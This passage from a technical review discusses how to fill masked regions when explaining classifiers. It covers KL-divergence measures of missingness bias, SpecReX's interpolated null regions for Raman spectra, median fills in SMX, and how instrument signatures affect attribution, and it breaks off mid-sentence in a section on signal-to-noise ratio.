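### Keeping the class frequencies the same

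The remaining standard applies to a whole dataset. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure missingness bias with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

D = Σ p′_c · ln(p′_c / p_c)

Here p_c is the share of unmasked inputs that the classifier assigns to class c, p′_c is the share after random masking, and the sum is over all classes. If the shares don't change, D is 0. When the unmasked predictions are spread evenly over C classes, D equals ln C minus the entropy that Jain and colleagues measured.

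Sridhar and colleagues illustrate the problem with brain scans. A vision transformer correctly identified a tumour, but it changed its answer to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. The shift towards "healthy" persisted across scans even when they avoided masking the central patches, where the tumour was most likely to be.

In that case the fill is at fault. But D alone doesn't separate this from a correct response to lost evidence. If a null region hides the peak's location in every spectrum, the classifier assigns every sample to B, and D is ln(1/0.525) = 0.64. If each spectrum has a 50% chance of being masked, D is 0.12. The classifier is behaving correctly, because many of the spectra no longer have a peak.

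A classifier that falls back on base rates can also fail, because D depends only on the predicted classes, not their probabilities. Suppose 10% of scans show a disease, and the classifier finds all of them when nothing is hidden. When everything is hidden, the ideal output is a 0.1 probability of disease for every scan. The most likely class is then always "healthy", so the predicted share of disease falls from 10% to zero, and D is 0.105.

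A score of zero doesn't prove neutrality either. If two classes have equal shares and masking swaps every prediction, the shares stay the same and the score is zero. D is most useful when the researcher already knows that the masked parts are irrelevant, as in the tumour example.

### Three fills for the same peak

The next table applies the standards to three ways of filling the region, again with A and B equally common. The results for the partial peak assume that the classifier responds smoothly to height.

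| Fill | P(A) | Free of class features? | Realistic? | Matches the average of 0.5? | Keeps class frequencies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null region without a peak | 0.095 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Partial peak, adjusted to give 0.5 | 0.5 | No | Only if such peaks occur | Yes | No |
| Same region from a random spectrum | 0.947 or 0.095 | 52.5% of the time | Yes | On average | Yes |

No row passes every test, and in this example no fill could. If the classifier is accurate, a fill without the peak has to give 0.095, so it can't also give 0.5. Since this region holds all the evidence, any fixed fill also gives every masked spectrum the same class, which changes the class frequencies.

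The conflict is smaller when the feature is rare. If the peak appeared in 2% of A samples and never in B, its absence would lower P(A) only slightly, to 0.495, so a null region would come close to the average. The two standards stay far apart when most members of a class have the feature.

### Can one just state the fill?

Perhaps nobody needs a neutral fill. According to Sarpong and Commey, every additive attribution is a comparison with a reference point, whether or not the user chooses it deliberately. On this view, users should be honest about which reference point they are using.

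*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states that the reference determines what an attribution measures. Its language model learned to predict hidden words, so the reference is the learned symbol for a hidden word, which appeared many times in training. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of small models whose correct attributions are known, calculates these attributions relative to a reference too. The reference is zero unless otherwise specified, because zero is "typically considered a neutral choice". Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that one could deliberately choose a reference that isn't neutral. Its target output could favour a particular alternative class, or be a tie between two classes, which would help to explain why the network predicted one over the other.

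This view works well for the null region. "The peak adds 0.852 compared with the same spectrum without a peak" is a complete and useful statement, and it doesn't matter that 0.095 isn't neutral. The view works less well when the comparison means little to the reader. For example, "the dog's head adds 0.6 compared with a black square in its place" is accurate, and stating the fill makes the result reproducible, but the reader wanted to know about the head and can't tell how much of the 0.6 is due to the square.

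A stated fill can also hide any feature that already matches it. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, integrated gradients with a black reference leaves out the black parts of a killer whale. In the peak example, a spectrum without a peak gets an attribution of 0 relative to the null region and −0.405 relative to the average, so only the average shows that the missing peak counted against A.

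This blindness can be defended if the reference means "absent", because a feature that equals the reference is then absent and shouldn't get any credit. That is reasonable for the black margin around a scan, but not for a black whale.

Sturmfels and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. One gives each pixel the permitted colour furthest from its own, so that no pixel matches its fill, but this fill reveals a lot about the original image. Random colours avoid this, though some will match the original pixels by chance. Averaging over many references from the training data avoids blindness to any one colour, but someone has to choose the distribution. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this only postpones the problem, and they do not name a best reference.

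### Pixels that are enough by themselves

Another approach avoids subtracting outputs. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is sufficient for the original classification when all other pixels are masked. A set is minimal if no smaller set within it is also sufficient. ReX's approximations to such sets cover 3 to 5% of the image on average.

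Testing whether a set of pixels is sufficient to keep the top class requires less of the fill than an attribution does. The fill may shift the probabilities as long as the top class stays the same, so a modest bias often won't matter unless the remaining pixels give that class only a narrow lead. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives an example in which the network recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, but a sufficient set of pixels kept that label with a confidence of only 0.04. A slightly different fill could easily have changed the top class. Kelly and Chockler therefore also define explanations that must keep a chosen fraction of the original confidence.

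Chockler and colleagues also dispute that masked images are illegitimate. They built a "Photobombing" dataset by placing random patches of colour over ImageNet photographs, and they call such an input "a perfectly valid image". Real objects often block each other from view, and covering one pixel doesn't change the rest. The classifier receives data, not the scene itself, and its response to a partly covered picture is part of its behaviour.

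That is a good answer to the claim that masked images are meaningless, but a valid image can still contain misleading evidence. ResNet-50 classifies a flatworm behind black squares as a "crossword puzzle". This is also a fact about the model's behavior, but it tells us little about the flatworm.

The fill still affects which pixels are sufficient. Chockler and colleagues note that the explanation is the empty set if the classifier already gives the fully masked image the original class. In the peak example, using a null region as the fill makes the explanation empty for every spectrum the classifier assigns to B, while the explanation for A is the region with the peak. If the fill contains a peak instead, the explanation for A is empty and the explanation for B is the region without the peak.

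### Requiring several fills to agree

Kelly and Chockler extend the definition in a way that addresses this. They replace the single masking value with a masking function, which can give each pixel a different value. The fill could then be another photograph, with the candidate pixels laid on top. They also allow a set K of masking contexts, which can come from different masking functions. In the notation of the masking equation, with K as a set of fills, a set of pixels E must satisfy

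N(m_E · x + (1 − m_E) · b) = N(x) for every fill b in K

where N is the predicted class and m_E is 1 for the pixels in E and 0 elsewhere. As before, no smaller set within E may also satisfy the condition.

In the peak example, if K contains one fill with a peak and one without, the empty set fails for both classes, because one of the two fills always gives the wrong answer. The region then becomes the explanation for both A and B, so the missing peak counts as evidence for B. No single fixed fill can make the region the explanation in both cases.

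The result now depends on K. Adding a fill can only rule out sets of pixels, so the smallest explanation either stays the same size or grows. One bad fill could make it much larger. For example, a pattern of black squares could lead the classifier to predict a crossword unless most of the photograph is visible. Agreement between fills is weak evidence when they share a fault. Patches of different colours, for instance, could all leave the outline of the sunglasses they cover.

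Including every possible fill would avoid the need to choose one. Kelly and Chockler prove that the result is equivalent to an abductive explanation from logic-based work, which is a minimal set of features that guarantees the classification whatever values the others take. That guarantee is probably too strong for photographs. In their ladybug example, a small set of pixels was enough for "ladybug", but adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the answer to "newt". A few per cent of a ladybug picture, placed on a clear photograph of a bus, would be even less likely to keep the "ladybug" classification. An explanation that held for every fill would probably have to include most of the image.

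A useful K would therefore contain fills that are plausible for the data and differ in ways that matter, such as whether they contain a peak. Someone must still decide what is plausible. Using several fills also helps only with sufficiency, because Kelly and Chockler found no natural way to extend their definition of necessary pixels (those whose masking changes the class) to several contexts. Their experiments set every masked value to 0, so they don't show how much explanations grow when different fills must agree.

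## How do interpolation and low-level noise make a plausible null region?

Requiring an explanation to hold under several fills helps only if the fills are plausible for the data. In a spectrum, a peak stands on a slowly changing background, so a natural fill is a straight line joining the background on either side of the peak, with a little noise added. *SpecReX* (Blake, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) builds this fill into a version of ReX that explains classifiers of Raman spectra.

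### A region with no peak and no damage

A Raman spectrum records how a substance scatters laser light. Most photons keep their energy, but a few lose energy to a vibrating molecule or gain it from one. The horizontal axis shows the size of this change as a wavenumber (cm⁻¹), and the vertical axis shows how many photons changed by that amount. Each kind of molecular vibration changes the energy by a characteristic amount, so it appears as a peak, or band, at a particular wavenumber. In biological samples, the background beneath the peaks comes largely from fluorescence.

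Researchers hope to use these spectra to diagnose diseases such as cancer. The differences between classes of disease are subtle, so researchers increasingly use neural networks to find them.

Blake and colleagues reject zeros for Raman spectra because they associate zeros with a saturated detector. They want a "plausible null region", which they describe as "devoid of Raman features, but also devoid of induced features". So the fill should remove the peak without leaving a mark that looks like an instrument fault.

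This aim combines emptiness and realism, two of the standards in the previous section. It doesn't require the classifier to be undecided, so a missing peak can still count as evidence for another class.

### A line between two readings

Blake and colleagues describe their fill in words and give neither a formula nor a noise level. Suppose the masked region runs from wavenumber ν_L to ν_R, and the readings at those two points are y_L and y_R. A fill that matches their description is

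b(ν) = y_L + (ν − ν_L) / (ν_R − ν_L) · (y_R − y_L) + ε(ν), with ε(ν) drawn from N(0, σ²)

The first two terms give a straight line between the two readings. The last term is Gaussian noise, a separate random number at each point, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the two end readings remain visible, the fill meets Covert and colleagues' condition for removal, because it doesn't depend on anything hidden.

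For example, suppose the background rises steadily from 90 counts at 680 cm⁻¹ to 130 at 760, and a peak in the middle raises the reading at 720 from 110 to 190. If we mask this region with a straight line between its endpoints, the line passes through 110 at 720, which is the background value. This removes the peak and leaves no jump where the line meets the rest of the spectrum.

Filling the same region with zeros would create a trough 110 counts deep at 720, although the peak was only 80 counts high. The trough would have vertical sides of 90 and 130 counts.

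If the masked region is too narrow, interpolation leaves part of the peak in place. At 710 and 730 the spectrum is still on the sides of the peak, with readings of 150 and 160. The line between them passes through 155 at 720, which is 45 counts above the background, so 56% of the peak's height remains. The next table shows how wide the mask has to be, assuming a bell-shaped peak that fits these numbers and ignoring noise.

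| Masked region (cm⁻¹) | Readings at its ends | Fill at 720 | Share of the peak's height left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 710–730 | 150 and 160 | 155 | 56% |
| 705–735 | 124 and 139 | 132 | 27% |
| 700–740 | 108 and 128 | 118 | 10% |
| 680–760 | 90 and 130 | 110 | 0% |

Even the 10% in the third row might matter. It is 8 counts, less than the noise at any one point, but the whole line from 700 to 740 is too high by that amount. With one reading per cm⁻¹, the average of the 41 readings would have a random error of about 1.6 counts. A network that combines neighbouring readings could therefore detect what remains of the peak.

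### How much noise is low-level noise?

Photons arrive at random, so repeated measurements of the same sample give slightly different counts. This variation is called shot noise, and its standard deviation is the square root of the expected count, or about 10.5 at 110 counts. Setting σ to about 10 would therefore make the filled region as rough as the real background around it. Noise at this level is roughly a tenth of the signal, far weaker than the noise in García-Peguinho and colleagues' audio study.

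With no noise, or with σ = 2, the region would be much smoother than anything a real instrument records at this signal level. If a classifier was trained only on real spectra, its training data contained no regions this smooth, so it may respond unpredictably.

Noise in the two end readings also affects the line. Their standard deviations are about 9.5 and 11.4 counts, which gives the line's midpoint a standard deviation of about 7.4. An error at the midpoint shifts the whole region up or down instead of averaging out. The average of 81 real background readings would vary by only about 1.2 counts. Averaging several readings near each end before drawing the line would reduce the problem, but it would also make it more likely that one of them lies on a neighbouring peak.

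Software usually rescales a spectrum before the classifier receives it, so the noise has to be on the same scale. If the software divides every reading by 2,000, a noise level of 10.5 counts becomes about 0.005. The correct σ therefore depends on how the data are prepared. ReX's *Index* lists an "occlusion_noise" setting, but its configuration page doesn't describe the setting or recommend a value.

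### How SpecReX searches a spectrum

SpecReX uses this fill to find a small part of the spectrum that is enough for the classifier's answer. Take a spectrum that runs from 400 to 1,800 cm⁻¹ and whose class depends on the peak at 720. The search goes as follows:

1. SpecReX picks random positions at which to split the spectrum, such as 650, 900 and 1,300. This gives four segments.
2. It makes four mutants. Each keeps one segment and has interpolated lines in place of the rest.
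3. The classifier labels every mutant. In this example, only the mutant that keeps 650–900 retains the original class.
4. SpecReX splits that segment at new random positions and repeats the process. The regions it has already filled stay filled. If several mutants retain the class, it continues with the one that keeps the smallest region.
5. It stops when no mutant retains the class, when the segments are too small, or when it has reached a set number of levels.

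Each mutant that retains the class adds to a responsibility map, which gives every point in the spectrum a score between 0 and 1. Responsibility comes from a theory of causation in which a cause scores 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If removing one peak alone changes the class, k is 0 and the peak's responsibility is 1. If either of two peaks is enough to keep the class, removing one has no effect until the other is gone, so k is 1 and each has a responsibility of one half. Calculating this exactly would take too long for a long spectrum, so ReX approximates it from the mutants it has tried.

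The result of a single search depends heavily on where the random splits fall, so ReX repeats the search, 20 times by default, and combines the resulting maps by multiplying or adding them. To extract an explanation, it restores points in order of responsibility, ten at a time by default, until the classifier returns the original class.

The fill affects each of these steps because it helps determine which mutants retain their class. If a line resembles the original class's peak, SpecReX may identify an irrelevant segment as important. This problem is worse because SpecReX prioritizes small segments, so a tiny segment that passes by accident will be explored before a larger one that contains the real peak.

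### Tests on simulated spectra

It is hard to check an explanation of a real tissue spectrum, because nobody knows exactly which peaks the classifier should use. Blake and colleagues therefore simulated spectra with known differences between the classes. Each spectrum consists of a smooth background drawn through five random anchor points, some peaks and Gaussian noise. They made three datasets:

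- In the single-peak dataset, class 0 has a peak at 250 cm⁻¹ and class 1 has one at 750. Every spectrum also has an irrelevant peak at a random position.
- In the double-peak dataset, class 0 has peaks at 250 and 750, and class 1 has peaks at 150 and 650 (although one caption puts the second at 750). The classifier needs both peaks to identify the class, and there is again an irrelevant one.
- In the complex dataset, each class has 18 peaks and more noise. Only one peak matters, at 370 for class 0 and at 1,100 for class 1.

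Each dataset also has a third class of spectra that lack one or all of the relevant peaks. This class was meant to make the classifier learn only those peaks.

The researchers trained networks on 10,000 spectra per class and kept 500 per class for testing and explanation. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the double-peak dataset and about 83% on the other two. The researchers compared SpecReX with three variants of SHAP: KernelSHAP, which masks inputs, and GradientSHAP and DeepLIFTSHAP, which use the network's internal calculations. They compared the tools by the average number of peaks in each one's map, reasoning that a spectroscopist has to examine every peak a tool returns.

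| Dataset | Relevant peaks | SpecReX, class 0 | SpecReX, class 1 | SHAP variants, both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single peak | 1 | 2.2 | 1.78 | 276–285 |
| Double peak | 2 | 22.62 | 5.46 | 279–283 |
| Complex | 1 | 1.06 | 10.66 | 582–601 |

SpecReX returned far fewer peaks than SHAP in every case, but its results were uneven. On the complex dataset, it was almost perfect for class 0 but returned about ten times the correct number of peaks for class 1. Its weakest result was for class 0 in the double-peak dataset, where it returned 22.62 peaks instead of two, even though the classifier made no mistakes.

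The search may be part of the reason. A mutant that keeps a single segment can retain the class only if that segment contains both peaks, which are 500 cm⁻¹ apart. SpecReX then can't narrow the segment further unless it also tests combinations of smaller segments. But the two peaks in class 1 are about equally far apart, and SpecReX returned only 5.46 peaks there, so the search can't be the whole explanation. The classifier needs both peaks, so each should in theory have a responsibility of 1, but in the examples that Blake and colleagues plotted, SpecReX highlighted both peaks, one more strongly than the other.

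The number of peaks doesn't show where they are, so a map with one peak in the wrong place would get a perfect score on the single-peak dataset. Blake and colleagues address this with plots of selected spectra, in which SpecReX's maps highlight the relevant peaks. The SHAP variants' maps often highlighted them too, but were so noisy that they were hard to read.

### Why the tests don't isolate the fill

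These results are encouraging for SpecReX as a whole, but they provide almost no evidence about interpolation. SpecReX differs from SHAP in its search, its definition of importance and the form of its output, as well as in its fill. Any of these could account for the difference in peak counts.

The form of the output probably explains much of the difference. SpecReX assigns responsibility to whole segments, so neighbouring points tend to have similar scores. SHAP scored the points separately, and small random differences between neighbours create many small peaks. In a series of independent random numbers, about a third are higher than both neighbours, so a series of 850 would contain about 280 peaks. The SHAP counts barely changed between the classes or between the variants, which suggests that they mostly reflect these random differences. Smoothing the SHAP map would have reduced the number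 of peaks without changing the fill.

Blake and colleagues also don't report which fill or reference values they used for SHAP. They didn't run SpecReX with any other fill, so it might have done just as well with zeros.

The simulated data also suit this fill unusually well. Both the fill and the spectra have Gaussian noise. More importantly, the third class gave the networks training examples in which a relevant peak is missing. A mutant without the peak therefore resembles the training data, and its correct label is "neither class". A hospital's classifier trained only on cancerous and healthy tissue would have no such class, and its training data might not include any spectra without a particular peak.

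A direct test would be simple because ReX's configuration file lets the user fix the random seed and choose the fill, including any fixed number, the mean, the minimum and the spectral fill. One could explain the same simulated spectra with each fill and compare how far each map's highest point is from the relevant peak. Running the spectral fill with and without noise would show whether the noise helps. No later study appears to have published this comparison.

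### Where a straight line goes wrong

The most common problem, shown in the table of mask widths above, is a mask that ends on the side of a peak. This will happen often because SpecReX places its splits at random. In the worst case, a split falls at the top of the peak. Suppose the background in the example continues to rise at the same rate and SpecReX masks the region from 720 to 800. The line then slopes down from 190 to 150, and at 760 it is 40 counts above the true background. The fill has replaced half of a narrow peak with a broad slope that was not in the data, which is the kind of induced feature that Blake and colleagues wanted to avoid.

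Repeating the search with different splits should reduce the effect of any one bad split but won't remove it entirely, because a wide peak is more likely than a narrow one to contain a split.

Overlapping peaks cause a similar problem even with a carefully placed mask. Suppose there is a second peak at 745, with the same width and a height of 60 counts. If we mask 700–735 to remove only the first peak, the right end of the line falls on the second. At 720, the fill is then about 35 counts above the background, although the second peak contributes fewer than 2 counts there. Masking both peaks avoids this error, but then nobody can tell which of the two mattered.

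Such overlaps are common in biological spectra. *Machine Learning for Biomedical Raman Spectroscopy* (2026) notes that a single band may also contain contributions from several compounds. Even a perfect fill would remove all of these contributions together. The explanation could then show that the band matters to the classifier, but not whether a particular protein or fat was responsible. Removing only one compound would require estimating its spectrum and subtracting it.

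Long gaps are a problem because the background curves. If B″ is the curvature of the background (the rate at which its slope changes), the largest error of a straight line across a gap of length L is at most

L² / 8 · max |B″|

Suppose the background is a broad hump that rises from 100 counts at 400 cm⁻¹ to 400 at 900 and falls back to 100 at 1,400. The magnitude of its curvature is 0.0024 everywhere. A straight line across a gap of 80 cm⁻¹ gives an error of about 2 counts, far less than the shot noise of 20 counts at the top of the hump. Across the full 1,000 cm⁻¹, the error is 300 counts and the line removes the hump completely.

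The second case is closer to SpecReX's first step, when each mutant keeps one segment and fills everything else. Later mutants inherit those long lines, so they may lack the background as well as the peaks. If the class changes, it isn't clear which loss caused it. A classifier might well use the background, since fluorescence can differ between tissues.

A gap at either end of the spectrum has visible data on only one side. From its description, SpecReX appears to use the first or last reading as the other end of the line. This is reasonable if that reading is typical, but a peak at the edge would again lift the line. Continuing the slope of the visible data instead is risky when the data are noisy. If two readings 10 cm⁻¹ apart each have noise of 10 counts, the slope has an error of about 1.4 counts per cm⁻¹, and a line extended by 80 cm⁻¹ could easily be 110 counts too high or too low.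 Holding the nearest visible value constant is less exact in theory but usually safer.

Finally, noise of the right strength can still look wrong. Shot noise grows with the signal, so a fixed σ that suits a weak part of the spectrum will be too small for a strong part. A σ of 10 is right at 100 counts, but at 10,000 counts it should be 100. Laboratories also often smooth their spectra before classifying them, which makes neighbouring errors similar. A common filter that fits a curve to 15 points at a time reduces independent noise to about 39% of its original size. If SpecReX inserts unsmoothed noise, the masked region will be more jagged than the rest, and a network may detect the boundary as easily as the edge of a grey square.

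### Would curves and Poisson noise help?

Blake and colleagues describe SpecReX as a proof of concept. They plan to improve the fill by using non-linear interpolation, which would draw curves, and by replacing Gaussian noise with Poisson noise. They would then check whether more realistic masked regions lead to more accurate explanations.

The Poisson distribution describes random counts such as shot noise. Its main advantage here is that its spread grows with the signal. At 110 counts it is almost the same as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.5, so its shape makes little difference. The shape matters more for very weak signals, because with an expected count of 4, a matching bell curve would give an impossible negative count about 2% of the time. Poisson noise only makes sense for raw counts, so the software would have to add it before rescaling the spectrum or convert the values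 back to counts first.

Curves should help with long gaps, since they can follow a bending background, but they could make the problem with narrow masks worse. In the first example, if we mask 710–730, we could fill the gap with a cubic curve that matches the spectrum's height and slope at each end. The spectrum rises steeply at the left end and falls steeply at the right, so the curve continues these slopes and reaches about 181 counts at 720. The original peak reached 190, so the curve restores 89% of it, whereas the straight line left 56%.

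The filled region would look more realistic than the straight line, with no sharp corners, but it would remove much less. Realism isn't enough if the surroundings still reveal what was hidden. A curve fitted only to known background points would avoid this, but the software would first have to find those points.

The researchers also plan more demanding tests of the whole tool. They intend to mix known biomolecules in the laboratory and measure Raman spectra of the mixtures, so that the relevant peaks are known but the noise and background are real. They would then use tissue from cancer studies and ask histopathologists whether the explanations are plausible. The laboratory mixtures would test the fill better, because experts can judge whether a highlighted peak makes sense but not whether the classifier used it.

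### What methods that mask whole zones use

One way to make masks cover whole peaks is to choose the regions before masking. This also helps because neighbouring readings in a spectrum carry much the same information, so hiding just one removes very little. With interpolation it removes almost nothing. In the first example, the line between the readings at 719 and 721 passes within one count of the original value at 720.

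Several methods therefore score larger regions. *Spectral zones based SHAP* (Contreras and Bocklitz, 2024) changes groups of readings together. GRASS uses the network's gradients to divide a spectrum into continuous regions, then calculates a SHAP value for each. According to Spectroscopy's *Addressing the AI Black Box Gap in Spectral Analysis* (2026), its developers tested it on 3,000 Raman spectra of three pesticides and their pairwise mixtures, and the regions it highlighted matched the substances' known signatures. The article explains how GRASS chooses its regions but not what values it substitutes in them.

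*Spectral Model eXplainer* (Ribeiro, Melquiades and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about its fill. In the method, SMX, experts divide the spectrum into zones, such as one for each chemical element. SMX summarises each zone as a single score and forms rules such as "the calcium score is above this threshold". For the spectra that satisfy a rule, it replaces the whole zone and measures how much the classifier's output changes. It repeats this on random subsets of the data and combines the results into a ranking.

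The default fill is the median of the training data at each point in the zone. Users can also choose the mean, zero, the minimum or the maximum, but not interpolation. Ribeiro, Melquiades and colleagues prefer the median because unusual spectra hardly affect it.

A median over the training data can contain a peak, however, and whether it does may depend on the class sizes. The researchers' simulated dataset, for example, has 116 spectra in class A and 126 in class B, and about 70% of each class is used for training (81 A spectra and 88 B spectra). The most important peak has an average height of 2.5 in class A but only 0.1 in class B. Since class B is slightly larger, the median falls within its range, at roughly 0.3, so the fill is nearly a normal class B region. The mean would be about 1.25, a half-height peak that neither class has.

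Replacing this zone removes the peak from an A spectrum but hardly changes a B spectrum. This fits the published rankings, in which a rule that selects only A spectra by the height of this peak came first for all three classifiers. The corresponding rule for B spectra in the same zone came twelfth, ninth and eighth. If class A had been slightly larger, the median would have contained a tall peak and the order would probably have been reversed. SMX still put the two zones that distinguish the classes first, in the right order, so the fill seems to have affected the rules within a zone more than the choice of zone.

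A median fill also does not account for the background of the individual spectrum. If the training median is 200 counts between 680 and 760 and the background of the spectrum in the first example rises from 90 to 130, the masked region starts with a jump of 110 counts and ends with a drop of 70. Interpolation avoids these jumps because it starts from the spectrum's own readings. The median is also much smoother than a single spectrum because it combines many noisy spectra, and SMX adds no noise to it.

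The exact fill may matter less when a classifier relies on a few strong peaks. On one dataset of X-ray fluorescence spectra from soil, the researchers compared SMX with SHAP, with a method that shuffles each reading between samples, and with a score calculated from the model's weights without masking. All four put calcium, manganese, silicon and iron at the top, in slightly different orders. But this was a simple linear classifier, and a neural network might respond less predictably to unusual fills. SMX has not been tested on Raman spectra, and its sensitivity tests varied several settings but not the fill.

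Interpolation would work well with expert zones if the zones end in the valleys between groups of peaks, because the line then starts and finishes on the background. This avoids both the half-removed peaks that SpecReX's random splits produce and the jumps that SMX's median can cause. However, overlapping peaks would have to share a zone, and the line would still fit a strongly curved background poorly.

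## What does "nothing there" mean when the instrument marks the data?

A straight line with a little noise is a guess at what an empty stretch of spectrum looks like. The guess can be wrong because every instrument leaves its own pattern in the data, called its instrument signature, even where the sample has no features. A classifier may treat a fill without this signature as a sign of a fault, a different machine or even a disease.

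### What the instrument adds

A simple model of one reading in a Raman spectrum has five parts:

y(ν) = min{ C, r(ν) · [s(ν) + o(ν)] + ε(ν) }

Here s is the light from the sample at wavenumber ν, and o is light from elsewhere, such as a faint glow from the microscope's lens. The response curve r gives the share of light that the instrument turns into signal at each wavenumber. Random noise is ε, and the ceiling C is the highest value the detector can record. Removing a peak changes only s.

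The instrument's limited resolution also blurs s slightly, spreading every peak over several readings. A jump between two adjacent readings therefore probably didn't come from the sample. Cosmic rays hitting the detector cause such jumps, and dead pixels or lost data can leave gaps.

Laboratories correct for some of this. In *Colon Tumor Discrimination Combining Independent Endoscopic Probe-Based Raman Spectroscopy*, the researchers removed cosmic-ray spikes, aligned the wavenumber axis using a polystyrene spectrum, and estimated the response curve from a certified reference target. Some marks depend on a single component. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which makes Raman microscopes, compared spectra of the same piece of silicon taken on two microscopes with different types of detector chip. The spectrum from the front-illuminated chip had no fringing, a regular ripple that back-illuminated chips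 can add.

### Can a saturated detector record zero?

SpecReX avoids zeros because, according to Blake and colleagues, a region of zeros in Raman data indicates a saturated charge-coupled device (CCD), the chip that detects the light. They give no source, and the claim is surprising because saturation normally means too much light.

*Saturated signals in spectroscopic imaging* describes saturation as clipping, in which a band that exceeds a threshold becomes a plateau. A contributor to the forum thread *Spectra saturation or detector saturation* explains that the electronics can cause the same effect, because once the signal reaches the largest number the digital converter can express, the recorded value stays flat even if the signal keeps growing. *Dynamic, single-cell monitoring of CAR T cell identity and activation* excluded spectra whose average intensity was more than three standard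 deviations above the experiment's mean, partly to avoid detector saturation.

Zeros could still arise in at least three ways:

- The software may write a zero as an error code wherever it detects saturation.
- The software may subtract one exposure from another. If both have reached the ceiling of a 16-bit converter, the result is 65,535 − 65,535 = 0.
- Some laboratories analyse the slope of a spectrum instead of its height, and the slope of a plateau is zero.

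These causes are possible but not documented. One suggestive case comes from an amateur astronomers' forum, where Leadbeater, in *Saturation ?*, commented on a spectrum with a "huge hole" where the response should have been highest. Leadbeater proposed that the cause was either saturation or badly placed limits on the part of the detector that the software reads. Excess light can also create false signals elsewhere on a detector. According to Redback Systems' *Redback RS40k User Manual*, this can happen in its spectrometer, which records a spectrum as several strips on one chip, when overexposure spills into neighbouring strips.

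So Blake and colleagues' claim may be right for particular software, but it isn't true of Raman detectors in general. It may not matter much to a classifier either. In two earlier Raman studies by Blake and other colleagues, on bowel and oesophageal cancer, the researchers removed saturated spectra before training. A network trained on such data can't have learned that zeros indicate saturation. A long run of zeros would just be unlike the spectra it was trained on.

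### What zero means after preprocessing

By the time a spectrum reaches the classifier, zero rarely means that no light arrived. The table shows what zero would mean for a spectrum whose five readings are 110, 130, 310, 150 and 100 counts.

| Form of the data | What zero means | Equivalent in counts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | No recorded signal | 0 |
| Scaled from 0 to 1 | The lowest reading | 100 |
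| Mean of 0, standard deviation of 1 | The average reading | 160 |
| Background subtracted, negative values set to 0 | At or below the estimated background | Varies with wavenumber |

All three kinds of preprocessing are in use. *Sensing Antibiotics in Wastewater Using Surface-Enhanced Raman Scattering* scales each spectrum from 0 to 1, while *Quantifying Components in a Model Vaccine with Machine-Learning-Augmented Raman Spectroscopy* subtracts a background and sets negative values to zero. The bowel cancer study, *Deep Learning Applied to Raman Spectroscopy for the Detection of Microsatellite Instability* (Blake, Gaifulina and colleagues, 2023), gives each spectrum a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It also "blanks" one region at a time to find which ones its network used, but doesn't report the value inserted. If that value was zero, each blank was a flat stretch at the spectrum's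 average height, well above the background in some places and below the peaks in others.

With background-subtracted data, zero is close to the null region that SpecReX is meant to use, except that it lacks noise. In the third row, zero would form a plateau.

### Three spectrometers of the same model

Whether a fill needs to imitate a particular instrument depends partly on how much instruments differ and how much those differences affect classifiers. Blake, Gaifulina and colleagues (2024) measured both in *System transferability of Raman-based oesophageal tissue classification using modern machine learning*. Three centres used the same spectrometer model and protocol on neighbouring slices of 61 tissue samples from 51 patients. Each sample belonged to one of five classes, from normal tissue to cancer.

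The wavenumber axes agreed to within 0.5 cm⁻¹, but the response curves differed by up to about 15% from one end of the spectrum to the other. The largest difference came from the lenses, whose own signals differed in shape by up to 30% even though the lenses were nominally identical. This matters because tissue gives a weak signal, and the lens supplied about 12% of the total near 1,350 cm⁻¹, where it contributed most.

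The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on spectra from the first centre: a convolutional network, a support vector machine (which can draw curved boundaries between classes) and PCA-LDA (which compresses each spectrum to a few numbers and separates the classes with straight boundaries). They altered the test spectra to imitate another instrument.

- They shifted the spectra by up to about 10 cm⁻¹ in either direction. The network and PCA-LDA tolerated the measured difference of 0.5 cm⁻¹, and the network tolerated much larger shifts. The support vector machine was particularly sensitive.
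- They added or subtracted a wave that imitated the lens signal. All three classifiers got worse once the change exceeded the measured 30%, and the support vector machine's accuracy fell most steeply.
- They tilted the response curve. All three coped reasonably well within the measured range.

The network was the most robust overall, though accuracy varied so much between repeated runs that Blake and colleagues advise caution about the ranking.

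They also trained classifiers at each centre and tested them at the other two, without correcting for the instruments. Accuracy was between 60.6% and 83.6%. On new patients at the same centre, it had averaged between 62.5% and 67.1%, so they concluded that the classifiers transferred well. But that comparison is lenient, because the other centres had slices from the same patients the classifier had trained on. The network trained at the first centre classified 100% of its own training samples correctly, but only 67.2% and 60.7% of the neighbouring slices at the other two. It had memorised something that didn't carry over, which could be the instrument's signature, small differences between slices or the noise in individual spectra.

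A classifier that tolerates a different instrument may not tolerate a fill. The simulations altered the whole spectrum in a consistent way, while a fill changes only one stretch. A straight line from 1,250 to 1,450 cm⁻¹ would probably remove part of the lens's signal along with the tissue's peaks. The lens's signal would then be missing from that stretch but present on both sides of it, which never happens with any of the three instruments.

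### Do important channels carry more information or just more light?

An instrument's signature can also affect which parts of the data seem important. In *Signal to noise ratio quantifies the contribution of spectral channels to classification*, Liu, Shenson and colleagues (2023) photographed 92 tissue specimens from nine bodies through a surgical microscope. They used seven light sources and three colour sensors, for a total of 21 channels, and trained a network to distinguish 11 tissues, such as nerve, fat and bone. To measure a channel's importance, they replaced all its values with its average over the training data and recorded how much the probability the network gave the correct tissue changed.

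Ranking the channels by importance gave nearly the same order as ranking them by signal-to-noise ratio, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Channels with a ratio below 20 decibels had no effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network gives more weight to channels with a high ratio, and that the ratio could help engineers choose channels for new instruments.

However, they calculated the ratio from the lights and sensors, not from the tissue. If S is the largest number of photons a pixel can collect in one exposure, the noise is √S, so

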